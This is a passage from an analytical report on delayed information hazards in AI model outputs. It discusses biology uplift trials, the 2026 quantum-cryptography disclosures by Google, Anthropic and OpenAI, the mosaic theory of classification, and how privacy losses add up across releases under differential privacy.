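*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of AI assistance in practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

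The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. With only nine successful participants, the trial could not rule out a worrying benefit, though it could rule out an enormous one.

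Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where participants solved problems on a computer and did no laboratory work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the participants weren't getting all the help the models could give.

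Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in a smaller trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. On a written planning exercise, participants with the model averaged 63% and those without it averaged 25%.

These results are consistent with each other if models are better at supplying knowledge than at teaching practical skill. Someone can learn the next step from a model and still ruin the experiment while carrying it out. This is reassuring about novices in 2025, but the barrier would then depend on the need for tacit knowledge, and better instruction or easier equipment could reduce that need.

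Each trial measures only how much help people got from the tools available at the time. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic alone has released several generations since. The comparison group's results are also out of date, because the internet of late 2026 includes material published since the trial. A developer therefore can't use the trial to show that today's models don't help novices. The trial also doesn't show that an answer that was useless to a novice in 2025 is still useless, since the same person could now ask a better model to explain it.

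Evidence about the newest models comes more from opinions than from comparisons. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. People who have just used a tool may overestimate how much they needed it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run more trials with human participants, develop new tests for CB-2 and commission independent assessments. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May 2026, although Anthropic had released several more capable models since then.

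These requests are reasonable, but a large laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse. By the time the result is out, people have usually stopped using the model that was tested.

### Answers nobody has published

Developers can't always judge an answer by comparing it with public knowledge, because models now produce results that nobody had before. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that AI systems have become significant participants in research, and that the human scientist's role can shrink to choosing the goal, prompting the system and supervising it.

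Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, so a reviewer could look up the argument and see what the model had added. The model also solved two open problems in black hole physics. A search would not have found those answers, because no one had solved the problems before.

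A reviewer who applied the availability test literally would give the solutions to the black hole problems the worst possible rating, because nobody could have got them elsewhere. Yet there is no apparent way to hurt anyone with them. The test measures how new an answer is, which is a useful guide to danger only when the reviewer already knows that the subject is dangerous. A developer that blocked every new result would lose the most valuable thing its models do. But if it allowed every result without an obvious misuse, it would be relying on its ability to foresee misuse, which McMillan and Abelson failed to do in 1940.

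The reviewer could instead ask how soon someone else would have found the result. That is hard to know, but judging by the three-piece example, it often matters less than it seems. If one reviewer puts a group's chance of finding the released piece unaided at 0 and another puts it at 0.5, their estimates of the increase differ by a factor of two. If they disagree instead about the combined chance of finding the other pieces, and put it at 0.5 and 0.001, their estimates differ by a factor of 500.

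When a result is new, reviewers usually do better to consider what else an attacker would need than whether a rival is about to publish. The exception is a result that others will almost certainly find soon, because releasing it adds very little danger.

Developers can't reliably judge an answer's danger by asking the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited papers only superficially related to the subject. A model with these weaknesses could raise many false alarms and still miss a link to research in another field.

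Fewer people may also understand a new result well. A physicist who spends years on a problem usually knows what the solution could be used for, even if they miss the most important use, as Louis Turner did. A user who receives the solution in an afternoon may not understand it well enough to ask how it could be used. The stakes are higher when the subject is security, as with the weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies found in 2026.

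### Looking again at earlier decisions

Since a judgement can go out of date, the frameworks should specify when developers must repeat it. Anthropic comes closest because it publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones, so Anthropic regularly has to reassess models already in use. Each report must include any consideration material to the analysis, which could include an outside discovery.

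If Anthropic began using certain powerful models internally between two reports, the next report must discuss whether those decisions still hold up "in light of any noteworthy new information." Delayed hazards call for this kind of reassessment, but the requirement covers only internal use of models that would otherwise escape review, not public releases or anything a model has told a user.

The schedule also leaves a gap, because a report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication. A discovery made just after that date might wait about seven months to be covered in the next report. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz remarks that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic publishes extra analyses between reports in response to more capable models, not to changes in what the rest of the world knows.

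Google's rules are looser. After a release, its risk assessments "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", which includes information about incidents. Google requires a new assessment of a later version of a model only if that version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. It reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate.

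OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on responding to critical safety incidents and on assessing the framework itself. An incident procedure is useful once something has gone wrong, but the best time to act on a delayed hazard is earlier, after a new paper has made an old answer dangerous and before anyone has used that answer.

Neither Anthropic nor Google requires anyone to recheck individual past answers. If a university laboratory publishes information tomorrow that makes an earlier answer dangerous, the models will be no more capable and there will be no incident to report. The companies' published rules don't assign anyone to look for such connections, although someone at either company might notice one and tighten the filters.

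## What did the cryptography disclosures of 2026 show?

Delayed hazards are easier to judge in cryptography than in biology, because specialists often know what an attacker still lacks and can estimate how much of it an attack would take. In 2026, technology companies disclosed three sets of results that could weaken important encryption if computers or attack methods improved. In March, Google published an estimate of the resources an attack would need but withheld the method. In November, Anthropic shared its findings with outside experts for two weeks before publishing them. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found other weaknesses but gave no details. Google's researchers made the March discovery themselves, while the later findings came from work with unreleased AI models.

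### Encryption and quantum computers

Public-key encryption lets people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. An attacker could calculate the private key from the public one, but today's computers would take far too long. Related methods produce digital signatures, which show who authorised a message or payment. Many websites, messaging services and cryptocurrencies use a version called elliptic-curve cryptography.

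A large enough quantum computer could do the calculation quickly, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which follow the laws of quantum physics. Nobody is known to have built one big enough, but the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, wants organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography before someone does. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines this as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The algorithms run on ordinary computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised two that use mathematical grids called lattices: ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

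### Google's hidden circuits

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, found a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography with a tenth of the computing resources. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney recalls that he wanted to publish the details, as he had with similar improvements, but this time he met objections. He thinks it possible, though not likely, that a quantum computer able to break encryption will exist within years. If one arrived that soon, some companies might not have replaced their encryption in time, and a published method might help attackers more than defenders.

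Google compromised by publishing the computing resources the attack would need but not the circuits, the exact sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the whole attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is a reliable qubit made from hundreds of less reliable physical ones. Toffoli gates are basic operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes. Either version could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, roughly a twentieth of the earlier estimate.

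The attack repeats a step called point addition 28 times. Google's circuits for a single repetition use either 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates or 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Twenty-eight repetitions of the circuit with fewer qubits, plus some table look-ups, take about 81 million gates, within the limit of 90 million. The number of qubits hardly rises because every repetition reuses the same ones. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* gives the figures for one step as if they covered the whole attack, which understates the number of gates by a factor of about thirty.

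Bischoff also reports that the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, so an attacker would have needed a machine with about twelve times as many.

Babbush and colleagues explain that their team used to publish such work in full but now feared that detailed blueprints would help attackers. They still wanted to disclose the computing resources an attack would need, because people who greatly overestimated the number of qubits required might put off replacing their encryption. They also worried that an estimate without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that Google consulted the US government and urged other research teams to follow its example.

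People who find software flaws often wait a few months for a repair before publishing. Google couldn't do that, because replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes much longer and is sometimes impossible. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are locked by an old type of script that exposes the public key, and many of their owners may have lost the private keys needed to move them. If Google waited until every vulnerable coin was safe, it might never publish.

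### A proof that accepted a fake

Google backed its estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove they have something without revealing it. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit for point addition, tests it on 9,024 random inputs, and counts its qubits and gates. A cryptographic tool then produced a short proof that Google had a circuit that passed. The program derived the test inputs from the circuit, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a 0.012% chance of passing every test (0.999⁹⁰²⁴).

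Those odds are valid only if the testing program works properly, and at first it didn't. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the security company forged a proof for a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. The fake circuit used nearly six million Toffoli gates, but a flaw made the program count none. Another flaw let the circuit perform operations that are impossible on a real quantum computer. Google's checking software accepted the proof as genuine.

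Google fixed the flaws, and Babbush and colleagues posted a corrected version of their paper on 15 April. The forgery showed that, before the repair, outsiders couldn't use the proof to check whether Google's circuits were real, but it didn't show that they were fake. Trail of Bits points out that such proofs still require readers to trust the software instead of the scientists. The company found the flaws only because Google had published the testing program and clear instructions for using it.

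A zero-knowledge proof also omits information that defenders may want later, so it can show that a problem is urgent but can't replace eventual disclosure. Trail of Bits notes that software companies normally release the technical details once users have had time to install a fix, and that defenders rely on those details.

### A match in two months

Google submitted its paper on 30 March, and André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published his own circuits 63 days later, on 1 June. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Bischoff says the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney, who designed the original circuits, calls Schrottenloher the first to match them and puts the interval at "almost exactly two months".

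Gidney says that Schrottenloher worked out the main ideas from Google's earlier papers. About four months before the proof, a Google paper on a different quantum algorithm had explained how to multiply numbers using fewer qubits. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of point addition, so Google had already published the most important part of the circuits it later withheld. Gidney and his colleagues knew that anyone who connected the paper to point addition could reconstruct the method, and they didn't expect it to stay secret through the year.

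Like earlier researchers in the field, Schrottenloher published everything so that others could reproduce his result. He mentions Google's concern about misuse but does not take up that argument. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, welcomes the publication because security teams can now check the estimates themselves. Ivezic runs a consultancy that advises companies on quantum risk, but the point holds regardless, especially after the problems with Google's proof.

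### Gidney's case for publishing openly

Gidney no longer favours zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. He argues that announcing a secret attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Google's paper had already led others to set up a public challenge on point addition.

He also argues that merely knowing a solution exists can help someone find it. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof who has the secret, and therefore whom to threaten. Gidney thinks this would be especially dangerous once a capable quantum computer existed.

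Google would have faced the problems of publicity and of revealing that a solution exists even if it had published its estimate of the hardware needed without the proof. It could have avoided both by saying nothing, but then cryptocurrency developers would have kept planning around a hardware estimate that was about twenty times too high. Publishing the method openly removes the reason to threaten the researchers, since they no longer have a secret to give up, but it also gives the method to every attacker at once.

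The benefit of the two months of secrecy is also unclear. It probably prevented no attacks, since there is no sign that anyone had a suitable quantum computer during that time. It might have mattered more if such a machine had been nearly ready. The 63 days are only the time until someone published a matching result, and a government laboratory could have found the method sooner and kept it secret.

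Gidney's experience suggests that a developer should check what it has already published before it decides to hide a result. If the main ingredients are public, announcing that the result exists gives people a reason to look for them, and the secrecy may not last after that.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

Unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards meant to replace elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic shared drafts of the papers with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published them on 30 November.

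Some of those cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers. The group judged that the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

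The result matters mainly for theory. It shows that if designers enlarged the lattices in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The current standards reach their higher security levels in a different way, so the finding doesn't directly make them easier to attack.

CIRG expects someone to improve the attack in the near future but doesn't know whether improvements will make real systems easier to break. According to Otto, Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the attack could never endanger systems in actual use. CIRG's caution is better justified, because two weeks of outside study can't rule out years of later improvement. Such improvements have greatly reduced the resources needed for quantum attacks on RSA, another common form of public-key encryption. Schrottenloher notes that researchers estimated in 2021 that such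 an attack would take 20 million physical qubits, while a more recent estimate is one million.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, also expects the attack to need less computation over time (*Now It Can Be Told*, 2026). He calls the result a huge development but not an imminent danger, because an attacker would need a quantum computer and an enormous number of operations and, as he understands it, current systems use these lattice methods only alongside other encryption. He doesn't understand why Anthropic didn't release the paper as soon as rumours began, since there was no imminent threat.

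The two weeks gave outside experts time to estimate the cost of the attack, so the public received an independent assessment along with the news. But the secret began to leak before the papers came out. On 28 November, The Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back findings that might upend the security of the whole internet, and people spent the weekend speculating.

One of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed posted a digital fingerprint of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Someone then used AI models to guess titles until one matched. A fingerprint can only hide something that is too hard to guess, such as a long random secret. The review period was reasonable, but by the last weekend the wait was probably doing more harm than good, because some of the rumours were much worse than the truth.

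Publishing the papers in full also helped defenders decide what to do next. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level they can, and combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that if someone later breaks one, the other may still protect the data. The group also wants AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. Those reports would preserve evidence of failed attacks, which researchers seldom publish.

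### Weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Officials saw no immediate threat. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that readiness now means being able to replace an algorithm quickly instead of trusting any single one.

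Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, have nothing to do with the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the affected systems or say whether both had found the same weaknesses.

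The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The faster schedule will require money and effort, which is some evidence that they take the danger seriously.

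Outsiders have less evidence than they did with Google's estimate, because they have no proof to check and no figure for how much computing power an attack would need. They do have some independent support. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, as saying that the discovery is new and valid. He too saw no immediate threat.

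VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, "no immediate threat" could mean only that nobody has yet spent enough on an attack. That would be much less reassuring than if an attack required a new kind of machine, since a rich company or government can buy computing power. VandeHei doesn't identify his source for the companies' belief, and the joint statement neither confirms nor denies it.

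### The reported pause in research

News of a pause in cryptography research came out gradually, mostly from unnamed people. On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs. On 3 December, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. According to a summary of the Times report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it, and had asked for this before the online rumours began.

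The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a reprint of a Reuters report, adds that Google also paused. It says Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei confirms that the government asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

These reports agree about the request, although they may rely on some of the same sources. There is less evidence about who stopped, when, and how completely. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results, but his remark didn't settle these questions.

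Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, get a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial AI users can do. The agency could use early access to warn defenders, but it also breaks codes and could use the same information to read other people's messages. The public would have little way of knowing which it had done.

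The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that people have good reason to trust an encryption system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so she thinks a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement.

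The events of 2026 give her some support. Schrottenloher matched Google's circuits in two months, and two AI companies separately found weaknesses in current encryption. But Schrottenloher could read Google's earlier papers, while few people can use the unreleased models behind the December findings. A pause at the leading companies could therefore delay some discoveries, at least until others have equally capable models.

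A pause may also limit what spies can steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could take the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Every unpublished attack stored on a company's computers adds to that risk. But if the companies stop looking for attacks, defenders may not learn which systems are weak or whether the new standards have similar problems.

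If the Times report is right, the NSA asked for something between a halt and open research. A small, well-protected team could keep testing important systems and report what it finds to the people who can replace those systems. This seems better than stopping all the work or letting it spread through a large company, as long as cryptographers outside the government can check some of the conclusions.

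### How the three cases differ

| | Google's estimate | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have to happen before harm | Someone builds a quantum computer with about 1,200 logical qubits, or finds a way to manage with fewer | Someone builds a large quantum computer and makes the attack enormously cheaper | Not public; more computing power may be enough |
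| Who could rediscover the result | Specialists who had read Google's earlier papers | Anyone can read it | Probably other groups with very capable AI models |
| What defenders needed to know | The cost of an attack and how far to trust the estimate | The full method, so that they could test the new standards | Which systems to replace, and how soon |

A reviewer can give Google's result a dated verdict that is easy to check later. In July 2026 a reviewer could have written that the circuits added little immediate risk because the largest quantum computer had fewer than 100 logical qubits and the attack needed about 1,200. The reviewer would have to follow both numbers. If engineers built a machine with 400 logical qubits and mathematicians reduced the requirement to 400, the attack would become possible, though neither advance would have been enough alone.

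Progress on the lattice attack is harder to track because nobody knows what an improvement would look like or who will find it. CIRG mentions a separate set of attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Because the conjecture is about computation in general and not any particular code, a reviewer could easily have seen the disproof as only a result in pure theory. CIRG describes the speed-up as slight, so these attacks aren't an example of harm, but they show how a finding in one field can help attackers in another.

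If others will probably find a weakness soon, hiding the method gains little time, and defenders need a warning more urgently. If rediscovery is unlikely, the method is worth protecting, but an announcement may do harm by telling rivals that there is something to find. Gidney's objection about Dantzig therefore also applies to the December statement. Anthropic and OpenAI have told every capable laboratory that weaknesses exist, although they have given much less guidance on where to look than Google did.

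They had a good reason to accept this risk. An organisation can replace a threatened system without understanding the attack, and a vague warning was enough to prompt some to act. Reuters reports that Google and the software group Mozilla sped up their own plans after the announcement. Bitcoin's price also fell sharply, which shows that a warning can cause losses even without an attack. Naming the affected systems more precisely might have limited the alarm, but it would also have shown attackers where to start.

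The lattice papers warranted more openness because they concerned the encryption meant to replace older methods. If Anthropic had announced only that it had found a weakness in post-quantum cryptography, organisations might have stopped upgrading and kept using older encryption that a quantum computer could break more easily. Readers needed to see how impractical the attack was in order to make the right choice.

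### Messages that attackers can store

Encrypted data can become readable years after someone sends it. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, relays a warning from the NSA, NIST and another government agency that attackers could copy sensitive data now, keep it, and decrypt it when they have a quantum computer.

Suppose a hospital sends encrypted records in 2026 that should stay private until 2056. It switches to new encryption in 2027, but an attacker has already copied the records. In 2035 the attacker gets a quantum computer that can break the old encryption. The new encryption protects only what the hospital sent after the switch, so the attacker can read the copied records 21 years before the need for privacy ends.

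Digital signatures usually carry less of this risk. Once a bank stops accepting signatures made with an old key, a criminal who later breaks the key can't use it to authorise a payment. Abandoned bitcoins are an exception as long as the network still accepts the old signatures.

Stored data also makes it harder to decide when to publish the December methods. If the weaknesses affect encryption and not just signatures, the methods could still expose old messages after every organisation has switched. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have a reason to keep the methods secret long after the switch, although secrecy would protect the messages only until someone else found the same weaknesses.

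For organisations with long-lasting secrets, the useful deadline for protecting data is therefore when they send it, rather than when someone builds a machine that can read it. "No immediate threat" may accurately describe what attackers can do in December 2026 and still be a poor reason for a hospital to wait another year.

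## Can developers see harmless answers adding up to something dangerous?

Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict access to their December findings because they knew which results were sensitive. When harmless answers add up to something dangerous, there may be no single sensitive result to protect. Schrottenloher, for example, worked out Google's hidden circuits largely from Google's earlier papers. To notice such combinations, a developer has to look across many answers, users and months. Governments have long faced the same problem with official secrets, and privacy researchers have solved one version of it mathematically.

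### When public facts become a secret

American officials may classify a collection of documents even if none of them is secret. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the collection must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items don't reveal. For example, a staff list, a delivery schedule and a building plan might each be harmless, but together they could show who receives a sensitive shipment, when and where. The government's detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), still cited the order as their authority in July 2026.

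To classify information under the order, an official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials can't classify basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security. They probably couldn't classify a harmless fact because it might combine with a discovery nobody has made, since nobody could describe the damage yet.

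Officials must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy, and agencies must periodically check their guides against a current assessment of the likely damage. These reviews help agencies find secrets that no longer need protection. To catch a delayed hazard, someone has to do the opposite and recheck items once judged harmless to see whether any have become dangerous.

In the best-known court case about combining public facts, the US government tried in March 1979 to stop a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had spent about six months piecing this together from interviews, visits and published material.

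According to the judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the government claimed it could censor even public information if collecting and combining it created an immediate and irreparable danger. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material. Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, gave evidence for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the article.

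Warren sided with the government. He found important concepts in the article that he couldn't find in public sources, so his decision didn't depend only on the combination of public facts. But he also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which facts were relevant and to ask the right questions. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need advanced industry and talented scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

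In the late 1930s, French physicists working on fission left a simple idea out of an equation, and other physicists took about a year to notice. Pointing researchers to the right idea can save them a year, even if the idea is elementary. For this reason, Bostrom treats drawing attention to a fact as a hazard in its own right.

The injunction lasted about six months. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter describing what he had deduced from public sources, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it in September. The government then dropped its case, and Morland's article came out in November. Meanwhile, scientists at a government laboratory had complained that the government's court statements confirmed that Morland was broadly right, something readers could not have learned from public sources.

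Two amateurs had pieced together much of the same information, so the combination was probably less rare than the government believed. But Hansen wrote his letter after months of publicity about the case, and nobody can tell how soon a second person would have succeeded without that publicity.

AI models can now help select relevant facts, which changes the implications of Warren's point about skill. A determined reader could ask a model to assemble a collection of facts, so a finished collection adds less to what that reader could do. The same help makes each separate public fact more useful to an attacker.

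### The mosaic theory and its critics

Lawyers call this argument for secrecy the mosaic theory. David Pozen studied it as a law student at Yale, and an abstract reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”* calls it a basic precept of intelligence gathering. According to the summary on the Yale Law Journal's author page, *David E. Pozen*, federal agencies relied on the theory more aggressively in responding to Freedom of Information Act requests after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

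In *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 WNYC Studios radio interview, Pozen accepted that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination, but objected that this argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". An agency can point to unknown adversaries who might use the information in some unknown way, and nobody can prove the agency wrong. In Pozen's worst example, the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the public without considering what each might reveal.

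By then the government had lost only one freedom-of-information case in which it used the theory. In that case, a reporter requested summary statistics on the use of a type of search warrant, and the court assessed the supposed danger for itself and ordered the release. The government's record is weaker evidence of abuse than it seems, because the government wins most national security cases anyway, as Pozen acknowledged.

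Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. A developer can accept the description without accepting every argument built on it. Almost any answer about chemistry or biology could be a piece of something harmful, so a reviewer who invokes aggregation should name the other pieces, or at least say what kind of piece is missing. Reviewers can also use the executive order's test of whether the answers together reveal something important that none reveals separately.

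A government agency loses little by withholding a document, whereas a developer that refuses too many questions loses customers. Developers are therefore probably more tempted to ignore the risk of harmless answers adding up to something dangerous than to exaggerate it.

### A theorem about separate releases

Statisticians face a more exact version of this problem. They want to publish facts about a group without revealing anything about any one member, even to someone who combines several publications.

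*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows how an older method of anonymizing records fails. Suppose two hospitals publish patient records without names, and each blurs ages and postcodes so that every patient matches at least a few others. Alice's employer knows her age and address and that she visited both hospitals. Her details match four records at one hospital and six at the other, but only one illness appears in both groups. The employer therefore learns her diagnosis, even though each hospital followed its own privacy rule correctly.

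Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to what an organisation publishes. NIST says that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who sees how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. If the exact number rises by one on the day you join the company, the employer can guess why. With enough noise, the employer can't distinguish a change of one from chance.

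The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Including your record in the data can raise or lower the chance of any possible published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. An observer who updates their beliefs correctly multiplies their previous odds by the ratio of the result's chance with your record to its chance without it. The result can therefore change the odds of any inference about your record by at most the same factor, even if the observer already knows everyone else's record.

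*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a staff survey. A manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee answered "no" when asked whether they felt supported. If the company publishes the totals with ε = 0.1, the manager's estimate will stay between about 48% and 52%.

The useful property for aggregation is that the epsilons add up. If the noise in each release is independent, the probability of seeing a whole series of results is the product of the separate probabilities. The limiting factors multiply too, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents:

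e^0.1 × e^0.1 × … (50 times) = e^(50 × 0.1) = e^5

Fifty releases with ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of 5, and the most they can change the odds grows from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of about 148. The manager's 50% estimate could now move as high as 99.3% or as low as 0.7%, even though each release on its own revealed almost nothing. To keep the total for all fifty at 0.1, the company would have to add fifty times as much noise to each one.

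Steinke proves that nobody can improve on simple addition for the strict form of the guarantee. But in Steinke's example, the worst case occurs only if the random noise falls on the same side in all fifty releases, a chance of about one in 10¹⁵. If the company accepts a one-in-a-million allowance for rare outcomes, another formula that Kazan and colleagues quote reduces the total from 5 to about 4.2, which still permits a factor of about 70.

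The bound also holds no matter what outsiders learn later. According to *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), an observer draws essentially the same conclusions whether or not your data is included, regardless of what else they know. The guarantee for a 2026 release remains valid even if somebody leaks a related database in 2030, but someone reviewing AI outputs for dangerous knowledge has no comparable guarantee.

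The theorem doesn't determine how large a total is acceptable. *Combining observational and experimental data for causal inference considering data privacy* (2023) reports that the Census Bureau used ε = 17.14 for some data from the 2020 census, and that Google's reports on people's movements had a monthly total of about 80. The census figure corresponds to a factor of about 28 million. Actual privacy losses may be far smaller than these limits, but limits this high guarantee very little privacy.

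### Why this doesn't work for dangerous know-how

A patient count that is off by three is still useful to a health official, but an instruction with a random error may be useless, or dangerous to an honest user. Developers can have models leave out hazardous details, as OpenAI's safe-completion training does, but this withholds information rather than adding error to it.

More fundamentally, differential privacy was never meant to hide general facts about the world. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a study that finds smoking causes lung cancer. The finding changes what people believe about every smoker's risk, including smokers who took no part. Differential privacy allows this, because otherwise nobody could learn anything from the study. Knowledge of how to do something dangerous is also general. It works for everyone who has it, and no individual's record contains it, so the theorem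 doesn't limit how much of it a developer releases.

There is also no agreed way to measure how much danger each answer adds. In the three-piece example from the start, releasing the pieces multiplies the group's chance of success by 2, 10 and 50, for a total factor of 1,000. It would be hard to give a developer a budget for these factors, even though they combine in the same way as those in differential privacy. A privacy engineer knows epsilon from the amount of noise they chose, but a developer would have to guess every factor, and the guesses would differ from one reader to the next.

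Developers can still borrow the idea of keeping a running total. Someone who approved fifty releases at ε = 0.1 by looking only at the latest one would miss the accumulated privacy loss. Similarly, a developer that compares each model only with the previous one may miss a gradual increase in risk.

### How Clio looks for patterns

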